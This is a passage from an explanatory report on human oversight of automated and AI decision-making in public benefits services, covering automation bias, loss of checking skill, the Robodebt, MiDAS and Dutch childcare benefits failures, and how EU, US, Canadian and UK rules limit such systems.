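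A survey of 86 AI systems in use, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), found that 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. The staff time this takes is hard to predict from a system's accuracy alone. In an example from the paper, two systems that differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy needed people to review 39.2% and 29.6% of their work to reach the same reliability target of 76%. For a service with 50,000 cases a year, that would be a difference of 4,800 reviews.

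### Losing the skill to check

Officers who stop deciding claims themselves may lose the ability to recognise a bad decision. The best-known evidence comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared procedures that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before AI became routine and the three months after. According to Sánchez, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

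The doctors may have become less attentive without the AI's prompts, but the study could not rule out other causes. Patients were not randomly assigned to the earlier and later groups, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss of skill would last. Sánchez treats the result as an early signal, and it is the only direct evidence of lost skill that his search found.

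Patients seem to benefit while the AI is running. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. Lost skill matters when the software is unavailable and when a person has to notice what it has missed. Noticing what the software has missed is an overseer's job, so the Polish result is relevant to a benefits office even if its software is always running.

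Results from Nairobi suggest the opposite. During the Penda study, the share of visits that first triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool. Korom and colleagues interpret this as clinicians learning to avoid mistakes. Clinicians may also have learned to write notes that satisfied the tool, but the doctors' ratings also showed fewer errors, which makes the first explanation plausible. An AI that comments after a person has tried may keep people in practice better than one that answers first, though this is a guess until someone compares the two directly.

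Not every skill is worth preserving. Ibrahim and colleagues accept some loss of speed at mental arithmetic, because calculators are highly reliable and the skill is narrow. They worry more about language models, which are less reliable and do work that involves judgement. New staff are a particular difficulty for the office, because a recruit who has only ever approved the software's decisions never acquires the skill that a caseworker with twenty years' experience may lose.

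### Blame without power

An officer may spot an error but be unable to do much about it. She may need a manager's permission to overrule the software, or the payment may have stopped before she sees the file. Her name is still on the decision, so if the claimant later complains, she becomes a "moral crumple zone" who takes the blame for the software's error, a danger Susienka also sees. Johann Laux, who researches the law of oversight, gives an example on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast. After two Boeing crashes, people at first blamed the pilots, although an automated system had kept pushing the planes' noses down.

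He also notes that people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is overseeing it. That trust is misplaced if the human can't oversee it effectively. A nominal check can therefore be worse than none, since claimants and managers may stop looking for other safeguards. Gaube and colleagues, citing Green, call the result an illusion of control.

Doctors may already be liable for a misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong AI recommendation, or for ignoring the recommendation if they reject a right one. Sánchez cites a September 2026 article reporting that the body that handles negligence claims for England's health service had received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

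People with real power to overrule a system can use that power unevenly. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) describes a study of criminal sentencing in Virginia, where judges received a risk score for each offender. Given identical scores, the judges used their discretion in racially patterned ways. The rules did not ensure that they recorded their reasons in a form others could examine, so the pattern was discovered only when economists studied the aggregate data. An office that lets officers overrule its software should record their reasons and look for patterns in both their decisions and the software's.

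Adding overseers doesn't always help. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to an example from hiring, they found that it could become unclear which of the two people formally in charge of oversight was responsible. Each could assume the other had checked.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues (2024) hold that an overseer can intervene effectively only with enough understanding to recognise when to act and enough control to do it. Gaube and colleagues develop this into five conditions. In the benefits office, they would mean roughly the following:

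- The officer can see the information that would reveal an error, which includes the claimant's file as well as the finished letter.
- She can notice the relevant detail, because the screen doesn't bury it and she has time to look.
- She can tell what it means, which takes knowledge of the benefit rules and of the mistakes this software tends to make.
- She has the authority, skill and willingness to overrule it.
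- Overruling it is practical at that moment, before the letter has gone out and without an hour of extra paperwork.

The conditions are plausible, and each corresponds to a failure described above, but meeting all five may not be enough. Gaube and colleagues tried their framework on four examples, including air traffic control and automated insulin delivery. It helped them find gaps in the planned oversight, but they did not measure whether it prevented harm.

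Penda's experience shows how much the last condition can depend on small details. Its team first considered running the AI check when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had usually explained the next steps, and taking them back was awkward, so the team moved the check to when the clinician finished typing in a field. Similarly, an officer will find it easier to correct a refusal before anyone has telephoned the claimant.

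A person who reviews an AI system's outputs one case at a time can't see how well it performs overall. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns of a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone independent had evaluated it. Researchers who checked it across 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez observes that staff saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they couldn't notice these error rates. Gaube and colleagues therefore want further layers of oversight above the person who reviews each output, with some people monitoring the system's overall performance and others checking that it complies with the rules.

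### Which remedies work?

Telling the checker why the AI reached its conclusion may not help them catch its errors. Lumbroso cites experiments by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. Kim and colleagues (2025) found the same with language models. People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they could check a source or notice an inconsistency. A draft letter should therefore link each figure to the page of the file it came from. A paragraph explaining why the refusal is justified may only make the refusal more persuasive. The links help only if the officer takes the time to open them.

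Another proposal is that officers record their own judgement before they see the software's, so that its answer can't influence theirs. Sánchez includes something similar in his account of good practice, but as a concept, not a tested method. Related evidence is mixed at best. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a 2014 trial in which cognitive forcing, a technique meant to make people stop and reconsider, failed to reduce diagnostic errors among medical students. The trial didn't involve AI, so it doesn't settle whether the proposal would work.

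The time this takes is easier to estimate. An officer who decides a claim before looking at the software's answer saves no time by using it. Even at ten minutes a claim, doing this for all 50,000 would take about 8,300 hours, or a year of full-time work for five officers. Doing it for a random one in 20 would take one officer about three months. That sample would keep officers in practice and show how often they and the software disagree when neither has influenced the other.

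Penda's managers found that installing a good tool was not enough. In the first month, clinicians who could see the red alerts resolved only slightly more of the flagged problems than clinicians who couldn't. The managers then coached them, appointed experienced colleagues as advocates, and told each clinician how often they left a red alert unresolved compared with their peers. The rate of unresolved alerts fell substantially. This worked because Penda had reviewed the alerts and found them generally sound. Scoring people on how often they resolve a tool's alerts would reward automation bias if the tool were often wrong.

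*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested whether a second AI could check AI-written clinical notes. The language models it tested were much worse at noticing what a note had left out than at checking what it contained. The researchers tried five kinds of remedy, including rewording the instructions and taking several votes, and none made the models usable for detecting omissions. Biro's physicians missed most errors of both kinds, but they were not particularly worse at noticing omissions. It may therefore make sense for software to check the statements in a letter while an officer concentrates on what is missing, though this division of labour still needs to be tested.

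Whatever remedy an office chooses, it can measure the result by planting known errors among the drafts and removing them before anything goes out. If officers catch 30 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is:

$$0.30 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{100}} \approx 21\% \text{ to } 39\%$$

A hundred planted errors are enough to distinguish a 30% detection rate from the 73% the office needs. The planted errors should resemble the software's real ones and be rare enough not to make officers more alert. Otherwise the test will measure how well officers check when they expect mistakes, which is probably better than usual.

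## What went wrong when public bodies relied too much on automated decisions?

Public bodies that don't measure their errors can keep making them for years. Agencies in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands used automated systems to look for overpaid or fraudulent benefit claims, and each demanded money from people who did not owe it.

### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran an automated debt-collection system known as Robodebt. Claimants had to report their income every fortnight, and by law their benefits depended on each fortnight's income. The tax office's records showed what employers had paid them over longer periods. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) describes how the system spread the tax office's figure evenly over the fortnights in the period, a method called income averaging, and compared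 the result with what the claimant had reported.

If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the system sent a letter asking her to confirm or correct her income. If she didn't reply, or couldn't explain the difference, it treated the averaged figure as correct and sent a second letter stating a debt. The government could then take the money from her tax refund or bank account, add a penalty, or use private debt collectors. Some of the periods under review were several years earlier, and many people struggled to find old payslips and bank statements.

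Suppose a casual worker is on one employer's books for a whole year of 26 fortnights, but gets shifts only in the first 13. She earns $2,000 in each of those fortnights and nothing afterwards. In the second half of the year she claims a benefit of $600 a fortnight and correctly reports that she has no income. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100 a fortnight. These rates are invented, but the method is Robodebt's:

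$$\text{averaged income} = \frac{13 \times 2{,}000}{26} = 1{,}000$$

$$\text{benefit due at that income} = 600 - 0.5 \times (1{,}000 - 100) = 150$$

$$\text{asserted debt} = 13 \times (600 - 150) = 5{,}850$$

She owes nothing but receives a demand for $5,850, because averaging has assigned half her wages to the months when she was out of work. The months when she was working don't offset this, because she claimed no benefit then.

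Suppose a man earned $1,000 in every fortnight of the year, claimed the benefit for the same 13 fortnights and hid his wages. He does owe $5,850. His tax record shows the same $26,000 as hers, and he also reported zero income for those 13 fortnights. No calculation based on those two sources could distinguish his case from hers, so someone had to look at payslips or ask the employer.

Staff had previously done this on a much smaller scale, reviewing about 20,000 files with discrepancies each year, according to extracts from the Royal Commission's report that the campaign group Self-Employed Australia reproduces. Officials assumed that the hundreds of thousands of unreviewed files also contained large debts. The Commission pointed out that a discrepancy did not necessarily mean an overpayment, and that staff had probably already found most of the real overpayments in the files they reviewed.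 Accounting Times' *Robodebt report casts doubt on legality of ATO data exchanges* quotes the Commission's finding that the new scheme could raise debts from tax data that neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed. The scheme also removed claimants' contact with compliance officers. Shortly before Christmas 2016, the system was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the Australian law magazine LSJ, which was about the number of files staff had previously reviewed in a year.

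The government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The debts had no proper legal basis, though some people may still have owed money. The government argued that four of the six people who led the class action had been overpaid, and when officials recalculated some debts from payslips, they still found that money was owed. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) refers to many documented cases of people whose deaths were connected to a Robodebt.

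The government was slow to correct the errors. It conceded in a test case in November 2019 that an averaged debt was invalid, and began making refunds in July 2020. A class action settlement added A$112 million in 2021. The Royal Commission then revealed thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen, and in June 2026 the court approved a second settlement with up to A$475 million in compensation. Most eligible people can choose either a fixed payment (A$1,000 or A$1,750) or an individual assessment, which may bring them more. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the individually assessed payments are expected to start in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

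The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts the total redress at about A$2.4 billion. That includes A$1.76 billion of withdrawn debts, much of which people had never paid. Refunds and the two settlements come to about A$1.34 billion, including some legal and funding costs. Robodebt was the largest part of a set of measures that were supposed to save A$1.7 billion.

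### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency used a $47 million system called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to decide whether people qualified for benefits and whether they had committed fraud. When it found a conflict in a claimant's records, it could send her a questionnaire, determine that she had been dishonest, and impose a penalty. The designers of MiDAS meant it to operate without human oversight, according to the local news organisation Bridge Michigan, and it did so for nearly two years.

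Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes a major fault in how the system imported data. The system often accused people of fraud based on incomplete information. Some innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars.

The 93% figure comes from a review of fraud cases and applies only to those in which the computer made the determination (Associated Press, 2017). Of every 100 people whom the computer alone found guilty of fraud, 93 were wrongly accused. The figure does not measure how often the system got ordinary claims wrong. Government Technology puts the number of people falsely accused at 20,000 or more. Bridge Michigan reports that the system flagged 40,000 people with valid claims in 2015 as having received improper payments.

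The agency could have discovered this with little effort by having staff investigate 20 of the computer's fraud findings, chosen at random. They would probably have found that 18 or 19 were wrong. The rule of three applies when errors are rare, but a very small sample is enough to show that a system is wrong this often.

In autumn 2015 the agency said employees would start double-checking the system's findings. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that the following April, auditors were still telling the agency to give people a better explanation of why it had accused them. The state agreed to broad reforms in 2017 and paid $20 million in 2022 to settle a class action. It also awarded the consulting firm Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS.

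### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare costs. From April 2013 to July 2020, it used a risk classification model to score applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The privacy professionals' association IAPP says this machine-learning model was trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications and used a few dozen indicators, including whether the applicant had a second nationality. The news site NL Times reports that the authority admitted income had also been an indicator since at least March 2016, and that people with low incomes received higher risk scores.

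A high score sent the application to an official, who was supposed to examine it; the score alone did not stop a payment. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, the model systematically gave high scores to certain claims from parents with dual citizenship, and officials then hastily marked those claims as fraudulent. Officials could check a parent's paperwork but not the reason for the suspicion, because it was hard to tell why the model had given a claim its score. The score was also a poor guide to fraud, since a parent could submit an inaccurate application through an honest mistake, such as miscounting childcare hours.

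The consequences were severe because Dutch law, as the courts then applied it, could make parents repay a whole year's allowance over a small shortfall or a missing document. Against Child Trafficking's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe*, which reproduces a Politico article, reports that debts to the tax authority pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty. More than a thousand children went into foster care. These totals cover the whole scandal, and the model may not have caused every case.

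The cabinet resigned in January 2021, shortly after promising affected parents €30,000 each. The data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million for privacy breaches in the benefits case, including its unlawful and discriminatory treatment of dual nationality. DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022) reports a second, larger fine over a list of 270,000 people suspected of fraud, only some of whom were connected to childcare benefits. Both fines were paid by one part of the state to another, so they did not compensate the parents. In its annual report for 2023, the authority said that "very little has changed" since the parliamentary inquiry (DutchNews.nl, *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data*, 2024).

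### Guilty until proven innocent

The three systems cannot be ranked by error rate because the evidence on each covers a different kind of failure. Michigan's 93% is the share of computer-made fraud findings that were false. The Australian totals count debts without a lawful basis, and the Dutch regulator's findings concern discrimination and privacy.

The agencies were more alike in what they required of the people they accused. A public body that claims a debt normally has to show that the debt exists, but under Robodebt a claimant's failure to reply was enough to establish it. Someone might not reply because she had moved house, her old employer had closed, or she was hiding wages, and the system treated all three cases the same way. In Michigan, people had to answer accusations that the agency had not properly explained. Dutch officials penalised families on suspicion.

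Reversing the burden of proof also makes errors harder to see. People who can't disprove a debt often pay it, and a manager may take the payment as confirmation that they owed it. Under Robodebt, the Australian government recovered money from nearly nine in ten of the people against whom it unlawfully asserted debts, so anyone who judged the scheme by its recoveries would have thought it was working well.

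The three agencies treated human review differently. Australia removed it from the ordinary process unless a claimant came forward with evidence, and Michigan removed it altogether for nearly two years. The Dutch had officials review cases after the model scored them and before imposing penalties, and still harmed people on a large scale. This is consistent with the experiments on automation bias, but the officials were probably also influenced by a harsh policy on suspected fraud, so we cannot tell from this case how much of the problem came from deference to the model.

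### Appeals that changed one case at a time

The government told people in Robodebt letters that they could ask for a review, and some who did won. By the end of May 2017, an administrative tribunal had rejected income averaging in about 29 decisions, but each decision protected only the person who brought the case. The government did not change its method or appeal to a court, which could have settled the question for everyone. It continued the scheme for another two and a half years.

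A single change to Robodebt's method would have stopped all the new false debts. The tribunal noticed the error repeatedly, but nobody with the power to stop the scheme acted on its decisions. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the departments tell senior officials about significant tribunal decisions, and that the tribunal's successor publish them. It also recommended that staff normally not collect a debt while someone is disputing it, which would have helped people who could not afford to pay during a dispute.

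In Michigan, the number of people waiting for a hearing passed 26,000 in April 2015. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that judges sided with the agency in only 21% of cases that did not involve fraud. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this figure does not give the error rate for all decisions. But it was low enough to give the agency good reason to review the decisions nobody appealed. Some people accused of fraud took time off work and gathered documents for an in-person hearing, then learned on arrival that the case had been dismissed.

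In the Netherlands, going to court did not protect people much either. According to BTW Media's summary of two parliamentary inquiries, the second found failures in the judiciary as well as in government and parliament.

People had to register for compensation from Australia's second Robodebt settlement, although the first had not required this. About 125,000 did so, according to the broadcaster SBS, which is less than a third of those against whom the government had unlawfully asserted debts. One person who objected to the settlement pointed out that the poor and vulnerable people Robodebt had harmed were unlikely to realise they needed to register.

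### Fixed rules and machine learning

Only the Dutch system used machine learning. Robodebt and MiDAS applied rules that people had written, and Robodebt's central calculation was simple enough to do on paper. None of the three was a language model, so they provide no evidence about how often current AI makes mistakes or how predictable those mistakes are.

The cases show what can happen when an agency acts on unreliable output at scale. A claimant who loses her tax refund to a false debt is harmed just as much whether a formula or a neural network calculated it. The lessons about burden of proof, appeals and review apply to current AI because they concern what people do with an output. Robodebt also shows that being able to explain a system isn't enough. Anyone who knew the formula could see why it would fail for casual workers, yet the government used it for more than four years.

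In one respect, current AI's mistakes could be harder to correct. Every debt calculated by averaging had the same legal defect, so once the government conceded, it could identify those debts and cancel them together. A language model that misreads payslips might make a different mistake in each file. A court would then have no single formula to reject, and officials might have to reopen every case to find out whom to refund.

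Machine learning adds a problem that the Australian system did not have, because a model trained on past corrections learns from the files that officials chose to examine. If they had examined poor families' claims more closely, they would have found more mistakes there, and the model could have learned that poor families were a greater risk even if everyone made mistakes equally often. Removing nationality from the indicators might not solve this, because apparently neutral information such as a postcode can stand in for nationality, as Amnesty International explains.

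### Were these failures of law and management?

Someone could accept all of this and still deny that the technology was to blame. On this view, the agencies broke the law and managed their staff badly, and a more accurate system under proper review would have avoided the harm.

For Robodebt, the first half of this is largely right. In late 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers had raised concerns that averaging might be unlawful. Policy advisers had warned that it might also produce the wrong amounts. The Federal Court of Australia quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the proposal put to Cabinet left out averaging and falsely said that the way of assessing income would not change. The Commission also found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet, failed to ask why the earlier legal warning had disappeared. In the Commission's view, it was apparent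 by early 2017 that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal, and the government should have abandoned it or changed it drastically. The software applied its averaging formula as intended, but people chose to treat averaging as a way to find overpayments, which it could not do reliably.

How much these people knew is less certain. In 2021 the judge saw little evidence that senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful, and remarked that a blunder is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. Documents that emerged later supported the more serious claim that officials had known it was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The parties settled, so no trial tested that claim.

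The second half, about accuracy and review, is weaker. Better software could not have distinguished the casual worker from the man who hid his wages, because the data did not contain the information needed to do so. Getting it would have meant contacting employers or going through payslips. At 20,000 notices a week, checking each one before it went out would have required staff to do roughly 50 times as much reviewing as before. The expected savings depended at least partly on not doing that work.

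Michigan fits the opposing reading best, since the agency could have repaired the data import and put staff back in charge of fraud findings. But review alone would not have justified using a system that was wrong 93% of the time. With the benefits office's figures, even checkers who caught every error would bring the yield to only 5.28 points per case, because they would have to redo nearly everything. Staff working alone would yield 6. The same output might still have been useful as a list of people to investigate, provided nobody on it was penalized until an investigator had finished. Finding 7 real frauds in 100 files could be better than choosing files at random.

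In the Netherlands, a more accurate model would not have solved most of the problem. Even if it had predicted inaccurate applications perfectly, officials could still have treated honest mistakes as fraud and made parents repay a year's allowance. BTW Media emphasises that selecting a claim for examination was not a final decision, and that the second inquiry described the scandal as part of a longer history of increasingly strict fraud policy. The law and the officials therefore caused much of the harm, though the model influenced which families suffered it.

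The argument from limited reliability still applies where bad law and bad management are involved, because they make each error more harmful and less likely to be caught, which is the subject of the argument's second premise. An agency with weak appeals and harsh penalties should give an error-prone system less to do than a well-run agency would. If Robodebt had sent only 20,000 notices a year, the number of files staff used to review, it could have reached fewer than 90,000 people before it ended, instead of more than 400,000. Someone outside the department would have had to enforce this cap, because officials who carried on after 29 tribunal decisions would probably have raised any limit they set themselves.

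## What limits do governments put on AI in public services?

A limit on AI use that a department cannot raise by itself has to come from a law or from a policy that a central office imposes on the rest of government. The European Union, the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia all have such rules.

Government limits on AI in public services differ in who can enforce them. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and its AI Act are statutes, so a claimant can take a breach to a regulator. The main American rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which is memorandum M-25-21 from the White House budget office. It binds federal agencies but, according to a footnote, "does not create rights or obligations for the public". Canada's rules are also instructions to departments. They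 are in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, and the Treasury Board decides what happens to a department that disobeys.

The UK has both legislation and guidance. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended the UK's version of the GDPR. The *AI Playbook*, which the government published the same year, sets out principles for departments, including meaningful human control, but it is guidance that claimants cannot enforce.

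### Banned uses

Article 5 of the AI Act has banned a short list of practices since February 2025. The one closest to public services is social scoring. A public body may not rate people on their behaviour or personality over time and then treat them badly in an unrelated context, or more harshly than their behaviour justifies. For example, an office could not refuse someone a disability benefit because they had been rude to library staff. The Act also bans predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling alone. A model that scored claimants for criminal fraud in this way might be illegal, though the Dutch childcare model, which predicted inaccurate applications, probably would not have been. More bans can be added, and one on tools that generate non-consensual intimate images takes effect on 2 December 2026, according to The DPO Centre, a data protection consultancy.

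These bans apply regardless of how often a system makes mistakes. Social scoring would be illegal even if every score were accurate, so the ban is based on what governments owe people rather than on limited reliability.

Article 22 of the GDPR matters more to a benefits office. It forbids solely automated decisions, meaning those made without meaningful human involvement, if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A government can therefore exempt its own offices by passing a law with such safeguards.

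Article 22 may still apply to an office when an officer turns a score into a refusal. Covington's *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025) describes the leading case, in which a lender refused someone a loan because of a poor score from the German credit-scoring company Schufa. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it.

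The UK has moved away from this approach. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions. A stricter rule remains for sensitive data such as health records, and Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act’s Reform Pillars* advises organisations to confirm that they have a legal basis for using such data. Nearly every disability claim involves health records, so to let software decide these claims alone, an office would still need either the claimant's explicit consent or a law authorising the practice in the substantial public interest.

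### Systems outside the rules

Robodebt is a useful test of what these rules cover because it used a formula written by people, with no machine learning. The GDPR would have covered it, since Article 22 applies to any automated processing of personal data. The AI Act probably would not have, because its definition of AI excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. M-25-21 similarly excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules".

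Canada's directive applies to simple rules as well as advanced AI, but the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* excludes systems that merely automate calculations or apply straightforward legal criteria, such as a minimum age of 18. Robodebt's averaging was a calculation, but no law prescribed it and it replaced staff's judgement about the evidence, so the directive would probably have covered it.

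Engineers can inspect written rules line by line, which is a reason to treat them more leniently, but the government used Robodebt's formula even though it was easy to inspect.

The rules do not cover some institutions, whatever software they use. M-25-21 covers federal agencies, so it would not have applied to the Michigan state agency that ran MiDAS. Canada's directive does not apply to the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and pays child benefit. The Dutch scandal began in a tax authority that also paid benefits.

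Canada applies its directive to any pilot whose results affect real clients. The United States exempts a pilot from the minimum safeguards if its scale and duration are limited and the agency's chief AI officer certifies it. The agency should still let people opt in or out "when possible" and apply the safeguards where practicable. An exemption makes it easier to find out how reliable a system is, and a small pilot can only harm a few people. However, M-25-21 gives no number for "limited", so an agency could count a pilot covering 5,000 claims as limited.

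### Tiers of impact

The AI Act classifies systems mainly by purpose. Its high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A provider can claim an exemption for a system that does only a narrow or preparatory task, such as sorting incoming documents, but must still register the system in an EU database. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted.

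These high-risk duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but McGinley reports in *EU Parliament Approves Amendments to the AI Act* that the European Parliament voted that June to change the timetable, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions. Benefits systems now have until December 2027, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices has until August 2028.

In the United States, a use of AI is "high-impact" if the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision with legal or other significant effects. Vought presumes this for decisions about benefits, including continued eligibility, fraud detection and penalties. An official can rebut the presumption in writing, for instance by arguing that officers rely mainly on their own reading of the file, and the agency must publish a summary. A use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so having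 a person in the process is not enough to exempt it.

Canada rates the risk of a project with a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. A score of up to 25% puts a project at Level I, up to 50% at Level II, up to 75% at Level III, and anything higher at Level IV. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover precautions such as audit trails, consultations and privacy checks. A department that earns at least 80% of those points deducts 15% from its risk score.

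Suppose a benefits system has 95 risk points. Its score without and with the deduction is:

$$\frac{95}{169} \approx 56\% \qquad\qquad \frac{0.85 \times 95}{169} \approx 48\%$$

The first score falls in Level III, where a person has to make the final decision, and the second falls in Level II, where the software may decide alone. Any project with a raw score between 51% and about 59% could drop from Level III to Level II in the same way. Some of the precautions, such as checks on data quality, may make the software more accurate, but others have little to do with whether its decisions are right.

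Questions about the decision and its effects account for only 60 of the 169 points. A project that got all 60 and no others would score 36%, which is Level II. This is an extreme case, since a real benefits system would also get points for other things, such as using personal data, but it shows that the level is only a rough guide to how much harm a wrong decision would do.

The questionnaire also handles uncertainty badly. If a department doesn't know the answer to a question, the instructions are to choose the option with the lowest score. On questions about risk, not knowing the answer therefore makes a project look safer.

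### Testing before use

M-25-21 requires agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, and the tests must reflect "expected real-world outcomes". If the supplier won't reveal how a model works, the agency can query the model and study its answers, or send the supplier test data and get the results back. The second method could let the supplier tune the model to the test, and the memorandum separately advises agencies to check that suppliers are not training on test data.

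The agency also has to write an impact assessment that compares the AI with its existing process and considers the effects of "using or not using AI". Both requirements are sensible, and the second makes the agency consider what would be lost by waiting. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system has to review the assessment, and a named official has to sign to accept the risk.

Canada requires peer review of automated decision projects at Level II or above, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. Under the April 2023 version of the directive, a department must consult at least one qualified expert for Level II and III projects and at least two for Level IV, then publish the review or a summary before the system goes into use. That version requires tests for unintended bias and other unfair influences on outcomes but does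 not explicitly mention accuracy. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed adding accuracy.

In the EU, providers of high-risk AI systems will have to test them against measures and thresholds set in advance, achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and declare that level. Article 27 of the AI Act also requires public bodies to assess, before using such a system, how it could harm people's fundamental rights, who is likely to be harmed, and what they will do if the harm occurs.

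None of these rules sets a numerical threshold for reliability. The percentages in Canada's questionnaire grade a project's impact and precautions, so a system that was wrong half the time could score the same as one that was nearly always right. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) criticises the EU for a related gap, the lack of any measurable standard of fairness.

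A single accuracy threshold would not work well for every public service. The benefits office needed software to be right more than 98.1% of the time to decide claims unchecked, but it could accept much lower accuracy from software that suggests which web page to read. Lawmakers could instead require each office to publish its own threshold before it sees the test results. The AI Act comes closest to this, although it lets the company that supplies the system set the threshold, and that company loses less from a wrong refusal than the claimant does.

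### When does a person have to take part?

According to *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from LOTI, London's local-government technology office, human review determines whether a decision legally counts as solely automated in the UK, and data protection law can also require it. The law firm Hogan Lovells uses "human involvement" for a person's part in making a decision and "human intervention" for a person's review of a decision that software has already made. The reviewer needs the authority, competence and discretion to change the result in the individual case.

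An office can therefore choose when to involve its staff. If an officer takes a real part in each decision, the rules on solely automated decisions do not apply. Burges Salmon's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* notes that many decisions fall outside these rules because they have some human involvement. Where the law allows it, the office can instead let the software decide and have officers review only the decisions claimants object to. If 2,500 claimants object, this takes about a twentieth of the time needed to check all 50,000 claims, but officers won't review the case of a claimant who is wrongly refused and doesn't object.

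Regulators have tried to stop offices from treating human review as a formality. Sourcepoint's *California CPPA adopts final ADMT regulations as Netherlands issues human intervention guidance* summarises EU guidelines that require reviewers to consider factors other than the software's recommendation and to make the review more than "a token gesture". In July 2025 the Dutch data protection authority advised assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. The law firm Stevens & Bolton reports that draft British guidance also rules out rubber-stamping.

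An officer with 72 seconds per case could hardly meet the Dutch standard. But a standard expressed in words doesn't specify how many errors she has to catch, and an office that falls short may find out only if someone complains or a regulator investigates.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them and stop them. The design must also help these people stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the body using the system to assign oversight to people with enough training, competence and authority. Neither article generally requires a person to approve every output, but for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

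Canada's directive requires a person to make the final decision at Levels III and IV but lets the software decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II. The 2024 proposals would have people review decisions at the higher levels for accuracy and appropriateness, and would require departments to record how often people overrule the system. The American memorandum requires only oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" and, where practicable, a fail-safe.

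### Notice, reasons and appeal

A claimant who doesn't know that software was used in a decision is less likely to suspect a software error. M-25-21's minimum practices do not require agencies to tell her. They do require agencies to give people affected by AI-enabled decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", but someone who has only a refusal letter may not know that this applies to her.

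In Canada, when a Level II, III or IV system contributes to a refusal, the department must tell the claimant in plain language what the system did, what data it used and which factors mattered most. It must also tell her how to challenge the decision. In the UK, Hogan Lovells says the information given to a claimant must explain how and why the software reached that particular outcome, and she must be able to respond to it. Under the EU's AI Act, public bodies will have to tell people when a high-risk system helps to decide their case, and people will be able to ask for an explanation of its role.

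Explanations are most useful when they include something the claimant can check. A claimant told "our system assessed your evidence" has nothing specific to dispute, but one told "we found no report from your doctor after March" can send the missing report.

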